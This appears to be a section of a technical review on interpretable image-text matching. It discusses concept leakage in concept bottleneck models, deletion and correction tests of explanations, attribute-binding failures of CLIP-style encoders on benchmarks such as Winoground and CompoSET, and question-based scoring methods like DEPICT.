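*Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google model with 3,072 unnamed coordinates that scores 62.9 on COCO and 89.1 on Flickr30k for finding images. GRASP's best scores, with BLIP, are 59.40 and 83.95. The Google model is built on Gemini and differs from GRASP in its training data and design, so the gap doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by naming coordinates.

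### What a combined score explains

GRASP's combined score is more accurate than its dense score alone because the dense and concept scores are wrong in different cases. A dense vector summarises the whole picture and can lose a detail, such as whether someone is leaning or sitting, but a concept value can supply it. Suppose two pictures have dense scores of 0.52 and 0.53 for the same sentence, and concept scores of 0.6 and 0.2. The combined scores are 0.58 and 0.55, so the first picture ranks higher. A user can see which concepts raised it above the second, but not why either picture had a dense score above 0.5.

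Most of GRASP's accuracy comes from its dense vectors, which are unreadable. On Flickr30k with ALBEF, dropping the concepts lowers R@1 by about 1 point, while dropping the dense vectors lowers it by almost 55. The concepts mostly help choose between pictures that the dense vectors already rank highly.

Some of GRASP's advantage over older combined systems may come from how those systems weight the two scores. SDLBT's combined score gives almost the same R@1 as its words alone with both starting models and on both datasets. On Flickr30k with ALBEF, for example, both are 78.61. The word score is probably so large that the dense score hardly affects the ranking, and a smaller weight on the words might have helped. Kim and colleagues also used GPT-4o mini as a judge, and it preferred GRASP's top result to the best older system's in 60% of cases on Flickr30k and the older system's in 33%. But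 GPT-4o mini also built GRASP's concept list, so it may favour pictures that fit those concepts.

A larger weight on GRASP's concepts would make more of the combined score readable, but it would also give more influence to the concept score, which ranks pictures poorly by itself. Kim and colleagues set the weight at 0.1 and don't report how accuracy changes as it rises.

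## Is the readable explanation the real reason for the match?

In the concept model of Shi and colleagues, the contributions of the named concepts add up exactly to the match score. The explanation can still mislead, because the value labelled "rubber" may depend on something other than rubber, or the displayed concepts may have had little influence on the result. Most research on both problems concerns concept bottleneck models that classify images, and researchers have applied only some of the tests to image-text matching.

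### Leakage

Leakage is information that concept values carry beyond what the concepts' names mean. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is yellow or rubber (or both). Its value for "yellow" is 0.9 for yellow objects, 0.4 for rubber objects of other colours and 0.1 for everything else. Rounding this value correctly identifies every yellow object. But the unrounded value also distinguishes rubber objects from other non-yellow ones, so the classifier can make the whole decision by checking whether the value is above 0.25. If a user corrects the value for a blue rubber cylinder from 0.4 to 0, a classifier that relies on it will switch from the right answer to the wrong one.

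Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this pattern in a similar either-or task when training put little weight on the concept labels. They measure leakage with mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For concept i, the leakage score is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\ \frac{I(\hat c_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

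where ĉᵢ is the model's value for the concept, cᵢ is the true value, y is the final label and H(y) is the uncertainty about that label. If half of all objects are yellow and half are rubber, independently, then knowing whether an object is yellow removes 38% of the uncertainty about the answer. The leaky value removes all of it, so its score is 0.62.

Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two classifiers on synthetic pictures of simple solids, and both scored 1.000 on the concepts and on the final labels. They then replaced every concept value with the true one. One classifier did as well as a classifier trained on true values, and the other scored 67 percentage points lower.

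A low leakage score doesn't prove that an explanation is good either. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares four designs and reports that one has almost no leakage, but only because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 papers on concept bottleneck models, found no standard way to measure leakage.

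### Why random concepts can classify perfectly

Leakage can be so complete that the concept names are irrelevant. Srivastava and colleagues prove in a few lines that random concepts can support full accuracy.

Let z be an image vector with d coordinates, and let a classifier trained directly on such vectors compute Wz + b. A concept layer B turns z into k concept values, c = Bz. Suppose B has full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Then BᵀB has an inverse, and we can define

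$$B^{+} = (B^{\top}B)^{-1}B^{\top}, \qquad B^{+}B = I$$

Multiplying the concept values by B⁺ recovers the image vector. A new classifier with weights V = WB⁺ therefore gives

$$Vc + b = WB^{+}Bz + b = Wz + b$$

Full column rank requires at least as many concepts as coordinates. Almost any matrix that meets this condition has full column rank, and such a matrix filled with random numbers from a normal distribution has it with probability 1.

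For example, suppose the image vector is (2, 1) and the original score is 3z₁ + z₂ = 7. An arbitrary layer computes "yellow" as z₁ + z₂ = 3 and "rubber" as z₁ − z₂ = 1, though neither formula has anything to do with yellowness or rubber. A classifier that gives "yellow" a weight of 2 and "rubber" a weight of 1 also gets 7, and it will agree with the original on every other image.

With fewer concepts (k) than coordinates (d), some error remains. Srivastava and colleagues derive an upper bound on this error that shrinks in proportion to 1 − k/d. However, random concepts can still classify well under their limit of five concepts per class. In their test on a network already trained to classify the birds in CUB, the classifier got 68.9% of the birds right with five random concepts per class. Under the same limit, an older concept model, the Label-free CBM, got 53.5%, and their own model got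 75.8%.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested whether the concept names matter by giving every training image the concept labels of another image, chosen at random, and retraining several models on CIFAR-100. The Label-free CBM scored 65.3% with the mismatched labels and 64.8% with the true ones. A "hard" bottleneck, which passes on only a yes or no for each concept, fell to 1%, which is chance level. Correcting 50 concepts lowered the Label-free CBM's accuracy to 61.2% but raised the hard model's from 62.0% to 64.0%.

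Yes/no values block this kind of leakage, and they needn't make a model less accurate. Park's model also uses them, but takes into account which concepts tend to occur together. Its accuracy was 65.5% with true labels and 1% with shuffled ones.

Blocking leakage lowers accuracy much more when the concept list is too short. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, kept only 22 of CUB's concepts. A model restricted to them scored 47.6%, while one with 500 extra unnamed coordinates scored 73.3% and recognised the 22 concepts about equally well. Training penalised the second model for mistakes it made when given the true concept values, so correcting its concepts still improved its answers. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the concept list is incomplete, even a model without leakage can only partly explain its predictions, so the more accurate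 model is the better choice. That is reasonable for someone who mainly wants to correct the model. But the unnamed coordinates, which add about 26 points of accuracy, don't help someone who wants to know why the model gave a particular answer.

### Matching without a free classifier

The random-concept result depends on a classifier whose weights can take any value. The model of Shi and colleagues instead gets its weights from the sentence, whose value for "rubber" should reflect how similar the sentence is to the word "rubber". If the image layer were random, its values would be unrelated to the sentence's, and the matches would fail.

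Removing the classifier isn't enough, because training also shapes the layer that produces the sentence's values. Like EZPC's single matrix, two freely trained layers could reproduce CLIP's own score through concepts with arbitrary names. The model prevents this by using a concept loss that ties both layers to the names and by setting negative values to zero, which makes CLIP's score harder to copy exactly.

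Neither feature prevents leakage in the values themselves. A picture's training label for "fur" is 1 or 0, but the model can compute a value of any size. If lynxes usually get a higher "fur" value than house cats do, that difference can separate them in the match score, and a reader who sees "fur" in the explanation will not notice. The training labels can also encourage leakage. For most concepts, a picture is labeled 0 simply because the concept wasn't on its class's list, so the "fur" coordinate is partly trained to detect classes that had "fur" on their lists.

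### Deleting the cited concepts

A common way to test an explanation is to keep only the concepts it cites and check whether the answer stays the same, then remove those concepts and check whether the answer changes. The model of Shi and colleagues has an accuracy of 81.74% on ImageNet. Keeping only the three concepts that contributed most gave an accuracy of 79.16%, compared with 54.91% for three random concepts that also contributed positively. Removing the top three lowered accuracy to 12.87%, compared with 47.80% for three random ones. The results on CUB were similar.

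These figures confirm that a few concepts dominate each score. Keeping all five top concepts gave 81.72% on ImageNet and the original 76.46% on CUB, but the scoring rule practically guarantees this. The score is the sum of the five largest products, so deleting everything else leaves the winning class's sum unchanged and can't raise any other class's. Deletion also changes the image vector's length, which the sum is divided by, but this rescales every class's score by the same factor. Renaming the concepts at random wouldn't change the results, so the test can't show whether the concept labeled "rubber" actually represents rubber.

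Deletion is more informative when a model uses more concepts than it displays. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights per class in three older models, between 49% and 98% of the models' decisions on CUB changed, so a list of the top five concepts would have explained those decisions poorly. The zero-shot version of Shi and colleagues' model, which matches arbitrary sentences with images, also adds up all its positive products and displays only a few. Shi and colleagues ran the deletion tests on the versions trained for ImageNet and CUB, so how much of a retrieval score the displayed concepts explain is still unknown.

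### Correcting concepts, and what the labels give away

Shi and colleagues also raised the value of every concept that a test image's labels marked as present, then classified the images again. As a control, they shuffled which coordinate each label belonged to, so they raised the same number of concepts but the labels no longer matched the coordinates' concept names.

| Change to the image's concept values | ImageNet accuracy | CUB accuracy |
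|---|---|---|
| None | 81.74 | 76.46 |
| Raise the concepts labelled present | 87.06 | 83.16 |
| The same, with shuffled names | 81.08 | 53.54 |
| Raise the labelled concepts four times as much | 77.26 | 71.74 |
| Set all other concepts to zero | 50.73 | 52.50 |
| Replace all values with 1 (present) or 0 | 49.41 | 58.64 |

The mild increase corrected 41% of the errors on ImageNet and made 2.7% of the correct answers wrong. The gain disappeared when the names were shuffled, so it matters which coordinates the program raises. However, the labels probably gave the model a large hint, so this result may be weaker evidence that the names are accurate than it appears.

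The object detector that labelled the training images searched each one only for the concepts on its true class's list. Shi and colleagues don't describe a different procedure for test images. They also report accuracy after deleting the concepts that the detector didn't search for, which implies that the test images had class-specific lists too. In that case, a concept can be labelled present only if it is on the true class's list. In CIFAR-100, such a list has about 17 of the 892 concepts, so raising the values of a few of them points strongly to one class, whatever the picture shows.

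This hint could account for most of the gain in the table. When Shi and colleagues removed every concept outside the true class's list, regardless of what the detector had found, ImageNet accuracy rose from 81.91% to 86.46%, almost as large a gain as from raising the concepts labelled present. The hint doesn't help every model, however, since the same deletion slightly lowered the accuracy of a version trained without penalties for unlisted concepts.

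The shuffled control doesn't settle whether the explanation is the real reason for the match, because shuffling breaks each concept's link to the true class as well as to its meaning. A better control would raise all the concepts on the true class's list, whether or not the detector found them. If accuracy rose just as much, the detections would add nothing. CUB's human-made attribute labels could also be used in place of the detector.

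The last two rows of the table are harder to explain if the match depends only on the concept names. Replacing the values with yes/no labels lowers ImageNet accuracy by 32 points. Shi and colleagues correctly point out that this discards the sizes of the values, gives the model inputs unlike those it was trained on, and treats every concept the detector missed as absent. But if accuracy depends on whether "fur" has a value of 2 or 3, the values carry information that the names don't, which is what leakage would look like.

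In the deletion tests, keeping every concept listed for the true class gives 86.46% accuracy, while keeping only those the detector found gives 50.73%. Much of the accuracy therefore comes from coordinates whose concepts, according to the labels, aren't in the picture. Either the detector misses many concepts that are present or the coordinates respond to something else, and the experiment can't show which.

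### The lobster in the crane

In a published example, the model retrieves a picture of the bird when searching for "The image shows crane, the animal". The three largest contributions to the match are 0.0489 from "cranes", 0.0215 from "wild animals" and 0.0142 from "lobster". "Lobster" also has the second-highest concept value for the picture, at 0.2801.

The "lobster" coordinate did raise the score for the picture of a crane, but it is unclear why. It might have responded to a colour, water or animals in general. A deletion test would count "lobster" as a genuine part of the explanation, since removing it lowers the score. A person has to look at the picture to find the mistake, and even then they could not spot a value for "wild animals" that was high for an equally bad reason, because that label fits a crane.

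Shi and colleagues tested the names more directly on 60 randomly chosen CUB concepts. They showed GPT-4o the images with the highest values for a concept and a set of random images, without saying which was which. The concept's name fitted 67% of the high-value images and 31% of the random ones. GPT-4o identified the high-value set 77% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The names are clearly better than arbitrary labels, but a third of the images that activate a concept most strongly don't seem to show it.

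### Asking people

In the user study by Shi and colleagues, participants saw ImageNet pictures with their correct labels and two lists of five concepts, one from the new model and one from SpLiCE, the method that rewrites a CLIP vector in words. Participants judged the new model's list more relevant than SpLiCE's in 55.33% of cases for the zero-shot version and 64.52% for the version trained on ImageNet. They judged it more informative in 56.25% and 66.57% of cases, respectively.

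These preferences are modest, and they measure how well a list suits a picture and its label. Someone who had never seen the model could write a list of typical features that would win the same comparison. Shi and colleagues also had AI models judge which of two descriptions contained more informative visual concepts. The concept lists usually beat explanations written by other AI models, but this test has the same weakness.

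A more useful study would show people the concepts for a picture and for two sentences, and ask them to predict which sentence the model will prefer. The study would have to hide each concept's numerical contribution, because otherwise participants could just add up the numbers. Another study could deliberately introduce a fault, for example by training the model with some "metal" and "rubber" labels swapped, and test whether people who see the concept lists find it sooner than people who don't.

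Knab and colleagues report that there are few user studies of concept bottleneck models, and that these often test only whether the concept names make sense. Even fewer studies test whether people can use the explanations to find a model's errors and whether the results improve when they do, and researchers often simulate the user in these tests.

Shi and colleagues give one example of such debugging. Their model confused barber chairs with barbershops, partly because the concept "a customer" counted for more in "barbershop". They traced this to the training targets, which came from a language model that rated "a customer" as more similar to "barbershop" (0.3618) than to "barber chair" (0.3070). Making the two values equal fixed five errors in a sample of 100 images and caused two new ones. Because Shi and colleagues knew the right answers and how they had built the model, the example doesn't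 show how well an ordinary user would do.

### The same tests for overlapping boxes

Geng and Tang report concept queries for their box system but none of these tests, and most of the tests would need a different form. Deleting a concept can't change a match score that contains no concepts. The score does split up by axis, however. If oᵢ is the length of the overlap on axis i and wᵢ is the width of the image's box there, then

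$$\log P(\text{text}\mid\text{image}) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} \log\frac{o_i}{w_i}$$

For a rejected pair, a researcher could find the axes whose terms are most negative and check which concepts' boxes are far apart on them. If the picture's box should be inside "rubber" but lies inside "metal", the axes that separate those two concepts should account for most of the low score. If other axes account for most of it, the concept probabilities aren't the real reason for the rejection.

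To test a correction, a researcher could take a rubber cylinder that the network has misclassified as metal and move its box the shortest distance that puts it inside "rubber" and outside "metal". The image's match score should then rise for the correct sentence and fall for the same sentence about a metal cylinder. Moving the box equally far towards a randomly chosen concept would be the control. CLEVR suits this test because the program that draws each object also records its material, so the researcher doesn't need a detector prompted with the answer.

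Leakage is possible here too, because an image's box consists of 100 numbers and CLEVR has only 15 concepts. A simple check would be to score many pictures of small yellow rubber cylinders against one fixed sentence. Pictures with the same concept probabilities should get about the same match score, and if they don't, the score depends on something other than those probabilities.

Renaming the boxes would change nothing, but Park's version of shuffling would be a useful test. The researcher would give each training image another image's labels, retrain the image network, and then run the usual joint training on true pairs. If the system still matched images and sentences well above chance, some of the matching that its explanations attribute to the concepts would actually come from joint training.

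## What a list of concepts misses in a sentence

Even when every concept value is accurate, two sentences with different meanings can have the same list of concepts. "A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" both get 1 for "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere" and 0 for everything else. If the match score uses only this list to represent the sentence, any picture scores the same with both.

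Lo (2026), in *The Limits of Binding in Dual Encoders*, proves that if a sentence's vector depends only on which words it contains, no image encoder can make up for the missing binding, which is the link between each attribute and its object. Lo adds that "a blue sphere and a red cube" should score like "a red cube and a blue sphere", even though the word order differs. The program therefore has to use grammar as well as vocabulary.

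Relations cause the same problem, since "a dog chases a man" and "a man chases a dog" share all their concepts. So does counting, because a list that records only presence can't separate "two cubes and one sphere" from "one cube and two spheres". Negation can be worse, because "a kitchen with no people" mentions people, so a list of mentioned concepts matches it better to kitchens with people in them. A negative value for "people" would fix that sentence, but the same approach would fail on "a cube that isn't red" if the picture also contains a red sphere, because the picture does contain red.

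One solution is to make "red cube" a single concept. Covering every combination of CLEVR's eight colours and three shapes takes only 24 concepts. But CLEVR has 96 kinds of object when all their attributes are counted, so "left of" alone would need 96 × 96 = 9,216 concepts to cover every ordered pair. GRASP's relation concepts, such as "leaning on", avoid this growth but don't record who is leaning on what.

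### One box for several objects

Geng and Tang train each input's box to lie where the boxes of all its concepts overlap. The box for "a red cube and a blue sphere" would lie in the overlap of "red", "blue", "cube" and "sphere". But training on CLEVR pushes "red" and "blue" apart because no single object has both colours, so with hard-edged boxes the four concepts have no shared overlap. Training the concept boxes on labels for whole scenes could create one, but "a blue cube and a red sphere" would belong in the same region. Because the match score compares input boxes directly, the two sentences' boxes could still lie in different parts of that region, but the losses that tie each network to the concepts don't push them apart.

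Cropping the picture to one object avoids the problem because "red" can then describe only that object. For a full scene, something else has to match each phrase to its object, and separate crops no longer show how the objects relate. Geng and Tang's concept space contains only attributes and categories, and they leave relations to future work. Their question-answering system handles scenes with several objects only by keeping a separate box for each.

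### How well current matchers do

The text encoder in a joint embedding processes words in order, so it isn't restricted to a list of concepts, but it often fails in the same way as one. Tristan Thrush and colleagues introduced the best-known early test of this, Winoground, in 2022. Each of its 400 items has two pictures and two captions that use the same words in different arrangements. To pass an item, a program must score the right caption higher for each picture and the right picture higher for each caption. The two correct pairs must therefore get the two highest of the four scores. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orderings, so random scores pass 16.7% of items. CLIP and other models of the time passed fewer than 10%, according to *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025). Thrush and colleagues estimated that people pass 85.5%.

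The later ARO benchmark keeps the picture fixed and swaps attributes or roles in the caption. Some of its wrong captions have their words shuffled into an ungrammatical order, so a program can reject them without using the picture. SugarCrepe replaced these with fluent captions in 2023.

Delisle and Perona (2026), in *CompoSET*, point out that Winoground's paired pictures usually show different scenes, so a program can sometimes match them by their general look. Their own test uses generated, photo-like pictures that differ in one edit, such as the colour of a tin. On average 8% of the pixels change, compared with about 97% in Winoground and similar tests. They ran 22 dual encoders, including these:

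| Model | Winoground (items passed, %) | SugarCrepe (accuracy, %) | CompoSET (items passed, %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 16.7 | 50.0 | 16.7 |
| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 7.5 | 78.6 | 4.4 |
| NegCLIP (CLIP further trained with swapped captions) | 8.0 | 83.4 | 7.0 |
| DreamLIP (trained on detailed captions) | 11.5 | 81.5 | 13.7 |
| SigLIP 2 (SO400M) | 15.2 | 84.3 | 13.9 |

All 22 encoders scored below 16.7% on CompoSET. Binding colours to the right objects was much harder for them than recognising a colour. When the edit gave one object a new colour, the encoders passed between 17.2% and 52.4% of items. When it swapped the colours of two objects, DreamLIP passed 18.6% and the other 21 passed at most 5.8%.

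An encoder that is insensitive to pairing would get close to zero on this test, so such low results don't establish Delisle and Perona's claim that the encoders systematically score the wrong pairing higher. Suppose an encoder scores "a red cube and a blue sphere" slightly higher than the other caption whatever the picture shows. It will choose that caption for both pictures, get one wrong and fail the item. This is especially likely when the two pictures are nearly identical.

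Large vision-language models (language models that also take images as input) do much better on Winoground. They process the picture and the sentence together, as a cross-encoder does. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (2026) reports 46.0% for an older model of this kind, against 7.8% for CLIP. In *DEPICT*, Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) got 75.5% from Qwen3.5-27B by asking a single question about the whole caption, and 80.0% with a more elaborate method that let the model reason before answering. *Test-Time Matching* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 exceeded the human estimate of 85.5%, but under a different matching score.

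CompoSET remains harder. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 42.5% of 200 of its items, Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 12.0%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 13.0%. Newer models may well do better.

Negation shows a similar gap. In NegBench, a program chooses among four captions for a photograph. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), which introduced the test, found that on one set of photographs CLIP chose correctly 82% of the time when the right caption stated what was present, and 3% of the time when it stated what was absent. One likely cause is that at most 0.7% of training captions contain negation, a figure that *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites from earlier work. Qwen3.5-27B reached 84.7% on another set of NegBench photographs.

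### Encoders, training or the comparison of two vectors

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the comparison itself is at fault. They first derive that the best vector for a picture of two objects points along the sum of the two single-object vectors. They then assume that an attribute adds the same vector to any object. Leaving out scale factors, this gives

$$(\text{cube}+\text{red})+(\text{sphere}+\text{blue}) = (\text{cube}+\text{blue})+(\text{sphere}+\text{red})$$

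so the two scenes get the same vector and no later calculation can separate them. The weak point is the second assumption. If "red" shifts the vector for a cube differently from the vector for a sphere, the two sums can differ. Kang and colleagues argue that small random differences wouldn't change their conclusion, but an encoder could learn systematic ones.

Lo proves that suitable vectors exist under a reformulated set of requirements. With 512 coordinates, a common size for CLIP, they exist for scenes of up to 256 objects. The proof doesn't guarantee that training will find them or that the score differences will be large.

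CLIP's vectors already seem to contain some of the missing information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, confirmed that CLIP chose the right caption over a colour-swapped one only 56% of the time on CLEVR scenes. They then trained linear classifiers to read an object's colour from a single image or sentence vector. On combinations of colour and object absent from training, the classifiers were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for sentences.

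They compare these figures with 12% for guessing among eight colours. The results are also well above a stricter baseline of about 50%, which a classifier could reach by knowing which two colours were present and guessing between them. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) offers the explanation that CLIP's vector for a scene is roughly a sum of parts, one for each object, and that these parts carry the pairing. The finding may not extend to every kind of scene. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) tested pictures of two faces and found that neither of its two encoders bound attributes to faces reliably under a single linear readout.

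If both vectors contain the pairing, training must have failed to make them express it in the same way. Lo shows how little reward there is for doing so. In a simplified version of CLIP's loss, a program that ignores pairing does worse by at most

$$(\pi + \pi_{impl})\log 2$$

plus a term that is tiny when the other wrong captions are easy to reject. Here π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and the second term is the share that happen to use the same concepts as the right one. If the two add up to one in 10,000, ignoring pairing costs at most about 0.00007.

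Koishigarina and colleagues could therefore improve binding without retraining either encoder. They trained one matrix to transform the sentence vectors, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers, and accuracy rose on ARO, SugarCrepe and COCO. But training on swapped captions is only a partial fix. NegCLIP, which was also trained on them, passes only 7.0% of CompoSET's items, compared with 4.4% for a CLIP model of the same size.

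The evidence suggests that failures on the two-object sentences here come more from training than from the encoders or from comparing two vectors. Nested descriptions may be harder, since Lo proves that, for one family of encodings that combine parts recursively, a swap changes the final vector less with each level of nesting.

### Keeping objects apart

A more readable remedy is to keep a separate list of concepts for each object. Suppose the picture has one list with "red" and "cube" and another with "blue" and "sphere". The program pairs each phrase with a different object and counts the concepts they share. The correct sentence scores 2 + 2 = 4. In the swapped sentence, "blue cube" and "red sphere" each share only one concept with either object, so the score is 1 + 1 = 2. A person can see which phrase failed to match and why.

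The lists have to stay separate. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) found that CLIP vectors for single phrases, such as "large red rubber sphere", worked very well for finding individual objects in CLEVR-style scenes. But averaging the phrases' vectors into one query put the right scene in the top ten in only 9.4% of searches, compared with 23.0% for ordinary CLIP.

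Getting one good vector per object from a picture is difficult. Researchers have tried "slots", a set of vectors each meant to capture one object. *Lost in the Slots* (2026) reports that current slot methods consistently do worse than keeping a vector for every image patch, and that they often lose objects' attributes.

Kang and colleagues use the patch vectors to build a table of similarities between every patch and every word or word fragment, and a small network turns the table into a score. The method replaces the rows for words such as "left of" with fixed patterns, because CLIP's vectors for them carry little useful information. Accuracy rose from 63.1% to 95.7% on a colour-binding test where guessing gives 50%, and from 30.5% to 63.7% on a spatial test where guessing gives 25%. On NegBench it rose only from 41.5% to 48.6%.

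They call the tables interpretable, but a word often has a low similarity with the patches that show its object, so a reader could easily draw the wrong conclusion. The network that scores the table is also opaque. Added structure does not always help this much. *BindCLIP* (2026) applies a structured scoring rule to CLIP's unchanged features and gains 2.6 points on ARO and 0.9 on SugarCrepe. *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) raised SigLIP 2's Winoground score from 10.75% to 13.75% but lowered CLIP's from 8.75% to 6.75%.

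### Asking one question at a time

A scene graph records objects, their attributes and the relations between them, such as which object is red and who is chasing whom. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (2023), or DSG, uses one to check pictures made by image generators. It splits a sentence into small statements about objects, attributes, relations and the whole scene, and records which depend on others, since "Is the cube red?" makes sense only if there is a cube. A vision-language model then answers a question about each statement. For a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere, the correct sentence gets a yes to all four questions, while "a blue cube and a red sphere" gets a yes only to the two about whether the objects are there.

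Ramos and colleagues compared this approach with a single question on the same network, Qwen3.5-27B, so differences in training can't explain the results. VQAScore asks whether the picture shows the whole caption and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. Soft-TIFA averages the probability of "yes" over separate questions. Both DSG and Soft-TIFA assume that "yes" is always the right answer, which fails for "a kitchen with no people". Ramos and colleagues' rule, Agree, also has the model answer each question from the caption alone, then computes the probability that the two answers match:

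$$a = p_{image}\,p_{text} + \bar p_{image}\,\bar p_{text}$$

Here p is the probability of "yes" and p̄ is the probability of "no". For an empty kitchen, the question "Are there people?" might get a "yes" probability of 0.05 from the picture and 0 from the caption. Soft-TIFA would score this answer 0.05, while Agree would score it about 0.95. The full method, DEPICT, averages Agree with VQAScore.

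In the table, GenAI-Bench and TIFA160 show how closely each score follows human ratings of generated pictures, where 1 is perfect agreement in ranking.

| Method | Separate questions? | GenAI-Bench | TIFA160 | Winoground (items passed, %) | NegBench (accuracy, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSG | Yes | 0.549 | 0.673 | 44.5 | 34.7 |
| Soft-TIFA | Yes | 0.546 | 0.762 | 64.8 | 19.1 |
| Agree | Yes | 0.671 | 0.763 | 65.8 | 88.3 |
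| VQAScore | No | 0.698 | 0.737 | 75.5 | 84.7 |
| DEPICT | Partly | 0.720 | 0.780 | 74.5 | 86.9 |

Much of DSG's loss comes from how it splits sentences. When Ramos and colleagues used its splitting step with their own scoring rule, the Winoground score fell from 65.8% to 44.8%. For 13% of Winoground caption pairs, that step led to identical questions for both captions, so they can't be told apart, which is also the problem with a list of concepts. The step also produced nothing for 47% of the negated captions in NegBench.

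With better questions and the Agree rule, the accuracy lost by making scores readable depends on the test. Separate questions still score almost 10 points below the single question on Winoground, where the meaning depends on how the whole sentence fits together, and a little below it on GenAI-Bench. They do slightly better than the single question on TIFA160 and NegBench. DEPICT matches or beats the single question almost everywhere, but half of its score comes from that question and can't be broken down. It is also slower, taking about 0.49 seconds per pair against 0.10 for VQAScore, and a dual encoder with stored image vectors would be far faster than either.

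The answers to separate questions can help a person find a mistake. In one example, DEPICT ranked the correct caption, "A bottle is not shown", third out of four. The list of answers shows that the model correctly predicted "no bottle" from the caption but gave a probability of about 0.7 that the picture contained one. The list doesn't show what in the picture led to this error.
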